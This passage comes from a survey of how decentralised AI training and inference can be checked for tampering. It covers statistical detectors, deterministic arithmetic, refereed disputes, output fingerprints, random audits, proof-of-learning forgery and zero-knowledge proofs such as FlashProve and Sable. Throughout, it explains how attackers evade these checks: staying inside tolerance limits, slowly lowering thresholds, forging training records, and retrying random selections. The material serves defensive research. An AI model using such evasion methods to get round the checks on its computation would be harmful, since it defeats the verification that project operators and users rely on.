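SENTINEL needs an operator to run the verifiers, so it helps the operator supervise strangers but doesn't let them supervise one another. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each verifier costs $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics processor. The operator must also ensure that honest participants run the first stage and the last two, because comparing middle stages wouldn't reveal tampering in those three.

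The warm-up needs honest machines in every stage, because it sets the first averages and thresholds. For a 40-layer model, Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the operator start with 40 of its own machines and later admit 280 public ones. The operator must therefore be able to run the whole model, though slowly, before anyone else joins.

After the warm-up, fewer than half of the machines in each stage may be malicious. If the operator assigns machines to stages at random, a lemma guarantees this with probability 1 − ε (here the permitted chance of failure) when the overall share of attackers is at most

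1/2 − √(ln(p / ε) / 2d)

where p is the number of stages and d the number of copies of each. For 13 stages and a 5% chance of failure, 100 copies would tolerate 33% attackers and 16 copies about 8%. With eight copies, as in the main tests, the limit is below zero, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

The problem is real even though the lemma is conservative. If each machine has a 25% chance of being malicious, a stage with eight copies has an 11% chance of containing at least four malicious ones. The chance that this happens in at least one of 13 stages is about 79%. The problem did not arise in the tests because each stage was assigned exactly two or three attackers. In longer runs of 30,000 steps, half the workers in each attacked stage were malicious and F1 still exceeded 80%, but only one attacker acted at a time. In another test, false accusations rose sharply when more than about 60% of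 the attackers acted together.

SENTINEL protected training in a test on 128 rented cloud machines, where the coordinating machines each kept their own moving averages and sent each batch to a random available worker in the next stage. However, with random routing, an attacker who escapes detection eventually handles batches from every coordinator and corrupts all their averages. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the detector could then flag every honest worker in the stage.

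### Detectors without a trusted machine

In peer-to-peer learning, each participant can use its own model as the standard of comparison. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, tested this approach with an existing filter called BALANCE. Participant i accepts the model of neighbour j if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ 2 × e^(−t/T) × ‖wᵢ‖

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models' parameters, t is the current round and T the total number of rounds. The permitted distance shrinks during training because honest models should grow more alike. No participant has to trust a central machine or a particular neighbour, but more than half of every honest participant's neighbours must be honest.

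The limit is generous enough that the filter would accept a model consisting entirely of zeros for the first 69% of training, because such a model is at a distance of ‖wᵢ‖ from participant i's model. Rangwala and colleagues measured how much damage attackers could do under this limit. Fifty participants, 30% of them malicious, trained models to recognise handwritten characters. The error rate was 29% when the attackers aimed just outside the permitted distance and the filter rejected their models. It rose to 91% when they aimed for 80% of that distance and the filter accepted their models.

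A tighter limit reduces the damage but leaves less room for honest neighbours whose data are unusual. With the attackers at 95% of the permitted distance, cutting that distance to a quarter of its standard value lowered the error from 90% to 34%.

Another drawback of the filter is that a participant must download a neighbour's whole model before rejecting it. With 299 neighbours and a 60-million-parameter model, that means downloading 72 gigabytes a round. Rangwala and colleagues' method, SketchGuard, first compares short summaries of the models, which in their tests reduced about 830,000 parameters to 400 numbers. An attacker who knew the summary formula in advance could build a harmful model whose summary looked normal, so each participant sends a hash of its model before a shared random number fixes the formula. Participants download only the models whose summaries pass, check them in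 full, and ban any neighbour whose model doesn't match its summary.

When 30% of participants were attackers, SketchGuard moved 30% less data than BALANCE whenever the filter rejected the attackers' models. It cannot catch an attacker who stays within the permitted distance, since BALANCE would accept that model too. The full check is still essential, because without it attackers just outside that distance raised the error from 29% to 68%.

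Since each participant decides alone, two honest participants can judge the same neighbour differently. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) proposes DFL-C, a scheme that makes honest participants agree on one set of updates. It scores each update by its closeness to the others and its stability from round to round. The agreement step works only if fewer than a third of participants are malicious. Among ten participants with three attackers, any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one honest participant belongs to both and can expose an attacker who sent the two groups different updates. Agreement requires extra communication and reduces the number of attackers the scheme can tolerate.

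In other schemes, a different participant averages the updates each round and may turn malicious once chosen. *TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses a blockchain to audit that participant. A program on the blockchain measures how strongly the new combined model depends on the median of the submitted updates, and rejects the model if this score falls too far below the lowest recent one. If the lowest score is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the permitted margin is one standard deviation, the threshold is 0.77. A combined model that scores 0.78 passes, and its score is added to the history, so an attacker could gradually lower the threshold. TrustChain also relies on a server to authenticate participants and on a robust aggregation rule to remove poisoned updates.

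### False accusations when attackers are rare

A detector's F1 score depends on the proportion of participants who are attackers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious and that a detector flags 92% of attackers and 1% of honest participants. It will flag about nine attackers and ten honest participants, so more than half of those flagged are innocent. In the mixed test described above, SENTINEL wrongly flagged seven workers, about 8% of the honest ones. At that rate, the detector would flag 78 honest participants along with the nine attackers, and about nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

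SENTINEL would probably do better than this when attackers are rare, because some of its false accusations result from errors that attackers introduce. It accused nobody in the runs without attackers. Still, precision measured with 25% or 37.5% attackers is a poor guide to the share of accusations that would be correct in a project where nearly everybody is honest.

Repeated testing makes the false-alarm rate even more important. If an honest machine has a 1% chance of a false flag at each step, independently of earlier steps, only 37% of 100-step stretches are free of flags. The machine would gain about 1.7 violations for every one the verifier forgives, and would eventually reach five. At 0.1% per step, it would gain only about 0.1 per violation forgiven, and a ban would be unlikely. Lower false-alarm rates protect honest machines but make tampering harder to detect. In the main tests,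 Dolatabadi and colleagues set target rates of 0.01% for each activation measure and 0.1% for each gradient measure.

### Honest participants with unusual data

Forgiving occasional suspicious results works best when their cause is temporary. In SENTINEL's pipeline, the operator supplies the batches, so an unusual one may reach any machine and the next will probably be normal. In peer-to-peer learning, however, a participant usually trains on its own private data. If those data are unusual, its updates will look suspicious in every round, and it could permanently lose its place or its payment.

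Uneven data made detection harder in experiments. In *MURIM* (2025), which tests a reputation system with a central server, the detector removed every dishonest participant and no honest one when all held similar data. With uneven data, a lenient threshold removed few participants, but more of the dishonest ones remained and accuracy fell. With 20% of participants malicious, Rangwala and colleagues found that error rose from 26% to 49% when they made the data highly uneven. Some of that increase may come from the harder learning task, which the experiment did not separate from the effects of the attack and the filter.

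Some defences divide updates into two clusters and discard the smaller one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest work whenever a round contains no attack. Looser clustering methods can treat scattered honest updates as noise while accepting a tight cluster of coordinated false ones. Attackers can also behave honestly in some rounds to build trust and poison the model in others. Zhang and colleagues try to recover the honest outliers by comparing them with updates from participants already known to be honest. Their method needs at least two such participants and a server that knows who they are.

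## Checking work by repeating it

Repeating a participant's computation shows whether the result is false, so it doesn't penalise honest participants for having unusual data. A statistical detector can penalise them because it only identifies unusual results. However, repeating every computation doubles the computing work, and honest participants' machines often get slightly different results from the same computation.

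### Why honest machines disagree

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. More digits make the errors smaller but don't remove them. In the common 32-bit format, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218.

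Different graphics processors split a long sum differently among thousands of parallel units, which can make their results disagree. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some machines calculate a × b + c with a single rounding at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. If results are rounded to three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second. Processors also treat numbers very close to zero differently and generate different random numbers from the same seed.

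Rounding errors can grow. When a language model writes text, a rounding error may tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, which changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, limits on how many tokens an expert can accept may also make one token's route depend on the other tokens in its batch. During training, differences accumulate because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *Hawkeye* (2026) therefore warns auditors that even a correct computation may not match their own result exactly.

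### Making every machine round the same way

The problem is easiest to solve when the machines are alike. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that uses fixed versions of its drivers and libraries and disables operations whose order can vary. A checker can then compare two outputs byte for byte. But participants who don't know each other own different machines, and settings that make results repeatable on one type of processor do not make them match results from another type.

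The company Gensyn built RepOps, a software library that imposes the same order of operations on all supported hardware. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) explains how it multiplies matrices. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so a processor can work on many entries at once, in any order. Only the additions within an entry have to follow a fixed sequence. The fixed sequence leaves part of the processor idle, and the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RepOps made training 67% slower and text generation 58% slower on an A100, a data-centre processor. On the older and smaller T4, training took nearly five times as long.

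Those measurements used 32-bit numbers on a single processor. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which modern processors handle much faster, so the comparison understates how much slower RepOps is than ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, later used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took about a month on 48 processors. Optimised 16-bit training of the same model was 6.8 times faster on eight processors and 5.2 times faster on 48.

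Donaghy and colleagues reduced the slowdown by training with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12 times slower than the optimised version on eight processors. However, using 8-bit numbers made the loss drift about 0.2 away from that of a 16-bit run. Auditors also need a hash of the training state after every step, and computing these hashes took 21% of the running time on 48 processors. The figure of about 60% is therefore a best case, and a project that would otherwise use fast 16-bit training should expect a slowdown of five times or more.

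Anyone can replay a step of OPEN-1B on their own computer and check that every bit matches. At the measured speed, one of the processors used for training would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay every step, so the plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each.

### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

If honest machines always agree exactly, two participants who return different results cannot both be honest. B-MoE chooses between the results by majority vote, whereas refereed delegation needs only one honest provider. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum devised refereed delegation for ordinary programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in a protocol called Verde.

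A client gives the same task to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, a referee looks for the first operation on which they differ. The referee can be the client, who may have very little computing power. For a training run of 8,000 steps, the procedure might go like this:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its training state at 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The hashes match at step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600.
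2. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th. The hashes match at step 3,340 and differ at step 3,360.
3. They rerun those 20 steps and send a hash for each. The first difference appears after step 3,347.
4. For that one step, each provider lists every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ.
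5. If the providers disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee checks them against the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee carries out that single operation.

A provider can't change its account partway through, because each checkpoint hash also covers the list of operations that led to it. The two providers rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the task. According to Arun and colleagues, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power it takes to run the model.

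The extra computation comes mainly from running the task twice. With a 60% overhead for RepOps, the total is 3.2 times the compute of an ordinary run. With the slowdown of the OPEN-1B run, it would be about ten times, still far less than a cryptographic proof requires.

If both providers are malicious and return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. When 20% of participants are malicious and a project chooses providers at random, every provider is malicious in 4% of pairs and 0.8% of groups of three, whereas attackers could win a majority vote in 10.4% of groups of three. These percentages assume that providers are independent, but Arun and colleagues warn that providers who rent machines from the same data centre may share its faults. The referee also makes it practical to treat any disagreement between replicas of an expert as an alarm, because a malicious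 replica that raises a false alarm loses the dispute.

### Allowing for rounding errors in a dispute

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) resolves disputes in a similar way but lets each machine use its normal, fast software. A provider's result becomes final unless someone repeats the computation and finds a difference larger than rounding could cause. If someone does, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single operation.

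The difficulty is deciding how large a difference to allow. When a machine adds up numbers xᵢ, the error cannot exceed

k × u / (1 − k × u) × Σ |xᵢ|

where k is the number of additions and u is the largest relative error from one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, this allows an error of 0.024% of their combined size. Real errors are much smaller because some roundings go up and others go down. A limit that holds with a probability of at least 99.9% is about 16 times tighter. Yao and colleagues also measured the actual differences between four types of graphics processor and set thresholds at three times the largest they found.

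A malicious provider can still make changes that stay within the limit. Yao and colleagues tested this by adding small changes after many operations at once, chosen to make the model pick a different next token. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, up to 12.6% of attempts succeeded under the worst-case limit and up to 2.4% under the tighter one. None succeeded under the measured thresholds, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. But applying the measured thresholds requires a committee of participants to repeat the disputed operation and vote, so this version again needs an honest majority, though only for one operation.

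TAO slowed normal running of this model by 0.3%. The experiments covered finished models, and long training runs are harder to check. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* argues that rounding differences would grow too large during training for a tolerant comparison to work. Checking a few training steps is more realistic, and *SciCheck* (2026) does this, starting from a saved state and a list of batches that the trainer has committed to in advance.

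### Fingerprints for generated text

Generated text is faster to check than to write. A model writes one token at a time because each depends on those before it, but a checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues report that this makes checking three to five times faster in practice.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which INTELLECT-2 used to check its contributors' answers, relies on this difference. The provider records a fingerprint of the model's last layer of activations for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint covers only the 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.

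To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through the 128 positions and values. For example, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), so its two coefficients can replace those four numbers. The fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for the full activations of 32 tokens in a model with 8 billion parameters. The checker recomputes the activations and compares the 128 values, first by their exponents, which give their rough size, and then by their remaining digits. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

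| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect it to have trouble detecting subtler changes, such as a slightly fine-tuned model or a minor edit to the prompt. It distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit computation only by a small margin.

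A more serious gap is that the fingerprint shows only that the text and activations match, not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. TOPLOC would therefore accept the poisoned answers of Blagoev and colleagues, including the one with the false sum, if the attacker computed the fingerprint correctly.

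Karvonen and colleagues close much of this gap by also checking how the model chose each token. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random. In a common method, the software adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how much randomness to allow. In the Token-DiFR method, the provider and checker use the same random seed, so they add the same noise to the scores and should nearly always pick the same token. Suppose that "cat" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, "dog" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the right choice is "dog". A provider who returns "cat" has chosen a token whose total is 0.3 too low, which is hard to explain by rounding. If the totals had been 2.399 and 2.400, a rounding error could easily have reversed their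 order.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the average gap showed almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits to save money. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when honest providers used different processors, though giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this. The method would probably catch a phrase an attacker inserted by hand, as long as the attacker cannot choose the seed, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

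*IMMACULATE* (2026) instead bases its tolerance on how far a provider's output scores lie from those of an ideal run at full precision. An honest provider's rounding should keep this distance within a predictable range, and a substituted model should push it outside.

### Participants who audit one another

Checking every contribution is expensive, and most of these methods need a trusted checker or referee. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, have participants check a random sample of one another's work without any server. Their method is for data-parallel training on public data:

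1. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines, and publishes a hash of the gradient.
2. The participants combine their gradients by centred clipping, with each participant responsible for one portion of the parameters.
3. They jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control.
4. This number selects some participants as validators and assigns each of them another participant to check. A validator recomputes that participant's gradient instead of contributing a new one.
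5. If a validator reports a false gradient, everyone recomputes it. They ban the accused if the report is right and the validator if it is wrong.

A participant could also cheat when combining a portion of the gradients. Without clipping, the differences between the inputs and their correct average add up to zero. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3. If a cheat reports 4 instead, the differences become −3, −2 and 2, which add up to −3. With centred clipping, the differences also add up to zero once the long ones have been shortened. To avoid sending whole gradients to everyone, each participant condenses its differences into one number per portion, using a random direction chosen after the results are fixed.

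Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on 16 participants, seven of them malicious, who trained an image classifier. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step. Honest participants usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the first attack, which is consistent with a simple estimate for one validator per step. The chance that an honest participant checks an attacker is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%, when all seven remain, and falls to 10% when one is left. At those rates, banning all seven takes about 37 steps on average.

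Accuracy recovered after every attack when two of the 16 participants acted as validators at each step, a job that took up an eighth of the computing power. One validator was enough for every attack except the small, coordinated shifts described by Baruch and colleagues. Clipping limits the damage from any one step, and the audits stop attackers from repeating it for long. Attackers can cheat only a limited number of times before they are banned, so Gorbunov and colleagues could prove that training to high accuracy takes about as many steps as it would without attackers, which robust aggregation alone does not guarantee.

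The method requires an honest majority, and every participant must be able to hold the whole model. Comparing hashes works only if honest machines compute identical gradients, so a project with mixed hardware would need something like RepOps. Newcomers must compute correct gradients for many steps in a row before their work counts, which discourages Sybil attacks by making an attacker's influence depend on computing power instead of the number of accounts. This won't stop an attacker with plenty of hardware.

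### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a project audits a randomly chosen share q of all batches and that an audit always exposes a false one. The chance of catching a participant who submits n false batches is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a 5% audit rate and 50 false batches, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

With a 5% audit rate, a free-rider who fakes a batch saves the cost of computing it 95% of the time and incurs the penalty 5% of the time. Cheating loses money on average when 0.05 × penalty is greater than 0.95 × saving, so the penalty must exceed 19 times the saving. If skipping a batch saves one cent, the loss of a 20-cent deposit is a large enough penalty.

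| Share of batches audited | Chance of catching at least one of 50 false batches | Penalty must exceed the saving per batch by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99 |
| 5% | 92% | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 9 |

Gensyn applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. One provider does all the training and saves checkpoints, and a second provider repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. With 20 intervals, a provider who fakes one has a 5% chance of being caught, and a provider who fakes ten has a 50% chance. If the penalty is large enough, this can deter cheating with much less computation than a second full run.

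A large penalty also makes false alarms more serious. If a tolerant comparison wrongly rejects one in 1,000 honest batches, an honest participant who submits 1,000 batches at a 5% audit rate can expect 50 audits and has about a 5% chance of losing the deposit.

Penalties deter saboteurs much less than free-riders. A free-rider gains a little from each false batch and has to cheat often to profit, whereas a saboteur may need to succeed only once. If the project audits 5% of batches, a single false batch has a 95% chance of getting through. If one success were worth $1 million to the attacker, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million, and no volunteer could put down such a deposit. To have a 99% chance of catching a single false batch, the project would have to audit 99% of all batches.

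Audits are more useful against sabotage that takes many steps. Ersoy and colleagues' single-stage backdoor worked best when the attacker inserted it gradually. A change spread over 100 batches would have a 0.6% chance of escaping an audit of 5% of batches. After catching the attacker, the project still has to repair the model by returning to a checkpoint from before the first false batch, which may be much earlier than the batch it caught.

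### Proof-of-learning

In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, an earlier method meant to check a finished training run without repeating much of it. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model, together with the data that led from each version to the next. A verifier repeats the stretches of training where the weights changed most and accepts them if the results are close enough to the saved versions. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging such a record would take as much computation as training the model honestly.

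Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged valid training records with much less computation than training takes, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They made small changes to arbitrary data points until a training step on those points appeared to produce the model they wanted. An attacker could therefore start with a stolen model and invent a training history for it.

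Jia later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as a goal for future research. The forgery depended on choosing the data afterwards. OPEN-1B prevents this because a public seed fixes the order of a published dataset, and the results must match exactly.

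### Correct work on poisoned data

None of these methods detects poisoned data. If the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues are in the training set, every honest provider will compute the same update, and the referee will have no dispute to settle. Donaghy and colleagues point out that their audit would expose data the trainer had not disclosed, but would not remove biases from the disclosed data. Investigators would at least know exactly which documents to search.

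If the data are private, as they are for FlexOlmo's contributed experts, a checker can repeat the work only if the owner trusts them with the data.

Another approach is to compare the finished models instead of the work that produced them. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the use of a weak referee to judging which of two models is more accurate. Two rival provers, at least one of them honest, report the models' answers and the correct answers for a sample of inputs. If the provers disagree about an answer, the referee looks up that one answer and from then on believes the prover who was right.

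In the most precise version, the referee samples only inputs on which the two models differ, however rare these are. This could in principle expose a backdoor, because if one model is clean and the other differs from it only when a trigger is present, every sampled input will contain the trigger. However, Canetti and colleagues proved that, without special knowledge of the models, the provers may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the input to find these inputs.

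## Measured costs of cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Checking a participant's work by repeating it requires a second machine that can run the same model, and the checker has to see the weights and the data. With a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted execution environment, the participant supplies the evidence, and the checker needs only an ordinary computer. Generating a proof still takes dozens of times as much computation as the work it covers. Secure hardware adds an overhead of only a few per cent, but its evidence is worthless once someone has extracted the keys from a chip.

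### How a proof of a neural network works

The participant, here called the prover, first publishes a commitment, a short string (usually a hash) that fixes every weight in the model. The prover then runs the model and records the intermediate numbers. If the work is correct, these numbers satisfy a long list of equations, and the verifier needs a way to check them all without checking each one individually.

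Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how random numbers help. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where (with a semicolon between rows)

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5), and computes

B × r = (5 × 2 + 6 × 5, 7 × 2 + 8 × 5) = (40, 54)

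A × (40, 54) = (148, 336)

C × r = (148, 336)

The last two results match. If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, C × r would be (148, 341) and C would fail the test. This false entry could pass only if the second random number were 0, a one-in-two-billion chance if the verifier draws from two billion values. For matrices this small, the test takes more multiplications than the product itself (12 instead of 8). With 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications and the product about 69 billion.

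Freivalds' test requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, including the weights. Modern proof systems avoid this by encoding the numbers as polynomials. For example, the weights 3 and 5 define the line f(x) = 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. A prover who used 3 and 6 instead would have the line 3 + 3x. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so comparing them at a random x will almost certainly expose the change.

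A procedure called sumcheck then reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one such point. Take g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1:

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, s(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, so the claim becomes that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = s(4) = 30.
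3. The prover sends t(y) = g(4, y) = 9 + 12y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 9 + 21 = 30.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 6, and asks the prover to show from the commitment that g(4, 6) = t(6) = 81.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false s(x), which would almost certainly differ from the true one at the random point. The prover would then have to defend another false total in the next round, and so on until the last value contradicted the commitment. Each variable takes one round, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of a billion terms. The method suits neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For other functions, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

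The prover must not know the random points in advance. If they come from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, nobody has to be online to choose them, and anyone can check the proof later. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values it reveals so that they leak nothing about the weights.

These proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. With a prime of 101, 60 + 60 gives 19, and a prover could present 19 as the true sum. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that prevents this by keeping every number in the model below its prime of about 2.1 billion. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's prover records about 20 million intermediate numbers per token. Encoding, hashing and checking these numbers takes up much of the computation.

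### From ten thousand times to under a hundred

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues, who developed Verde, put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times plain execution or more. They said that proving a single training step of a small model takes about 15 minutes.

Since then, proofs of inference (running a finished model) have come to require much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is meant to let users confirm which model answered them, and could help regulators check that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

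*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 processor proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

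That speed depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 but only 17 for a single request, which therefore takes about a minute. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens to prove the same model. FlashProve is roughly 900 times faster than that system on a single request and 5,700 times faster in batches, though differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

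*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times the baseline across all runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was the same model running on eight H100s with fast 8-bit arithmetic. The paper describes it as prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing new text usually takes more time per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for long answers.

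### Why inactive experts cost little

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, and FlashProve proves only the computation that took place. The prover still commits to all the experts, so it can't substitute a different one. Proving every expert for every token would involve about 25 times as many parameters.

Skipping unused experts makes a proof of such a large model feasible, but it doesn't explain why the ratio is as low as 72, because ordinary inference skips them too. The saving is also smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Solberg compared two Qwen3 models of similar total size, one that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and a mixture of experts that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion. Proving 4,096 tokens took 122 seconds for the first and 85 for the second. The work on attention layers and on the commitment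 to the weights does not shrink when a token uses fewer experts.

In all these tests, one prover held the whole model. In a decentralised system, the owner of each expert would have to prove that expert's output and link the proof to the inputs that other participants supplied. The proof would then expose an owner who falsified the outputs of an honest expert but, like a vote among replicas, would not detect a backdoor already in the expert.

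### How much of an answer the proof covers

FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the model processes. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof checks the choice of only one token, the most likely continuation of the whole text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than being the model's first choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that a provider cuts short passes as a shorter reply.

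This gap matters for reinforcement learning, where participants submit written answers. Blagoev and colleagues' attacks added a phrase to a correct answer, which a check on the final token alone would miss. Sable covers every generated token, the decision to stop, and sampling from a random seed that the prover did not choose. It should therefore reject an answer with a phrase inserted by hand, although Solberg did not test this attack.

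Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 50 times as long as Solberg's inference program took to process the same tokens, and 41 times as long for a text of 16,384 tokens. Compared with standard software using 8-bit arithmetic, the factor was about 90, close to FlashProve's. For the mixture-of-experts model, proving took only 17 to 21 times as long as Solberg's program, mainly because the program generates text very slowly with that model. Compared with prefill alone, proving took 41 times as long.

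Sable's proofs are also larger, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and they are not zero-knowledge, whereas FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a private model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, which changes its answers slightly. FlashProve's version predicted a different next token than the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The figure was 13.7% for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A project that wants exact proofs has to use the whole-number model for its real work too, because an honest participant running the floating-point model could produce an answer that no proof will match.

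The software can also contain a mistake even when the mathematics is sound. The FlashProve team wrote its main security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and built a slow verifier in Lean alongside the fast one. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system.

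### Proving a random sample

FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, proves only parts of an ordinary floating-point run, so it does not need a whole-number model. The software records intermediate results during the run, and the prover then commits to them. A hash of the commitment selects random blocks of the computation, and the proof shows that each selected block is correct to within rounding error.

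The chance of catching fraud grows with the number of blocks checked, as it does with random audits. If half the work is false, checking 20 blocks misses the fraud about once in a million attempts. But a prover who computes the hash alone can retry in private until the selection avoids the false blocks. Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and therefore takes 105 samples from each of three groups. Within one group, the chance that any attempt succeeds is then at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or about one in two trillion. If somebody else supplies the random seed, 153 samples in total are enough, instead of 315.

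Under the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half the computation and still pass. Reducing that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running a smaller or more compressed model, and explicitly excludes minor tampering by someone who performs the full computation. It would therefore do little against a saboteur who changes a few tokens. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

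### Proofs of training

None of these systems proves training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of inference from proofs that each training step ran correctly, which have to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. FlashProve can spread its 39-minute commitment over 16 million requests because the weights stay the same, but training changes the weights at every step, so a proof of training also has to show how each new set follows from the last.

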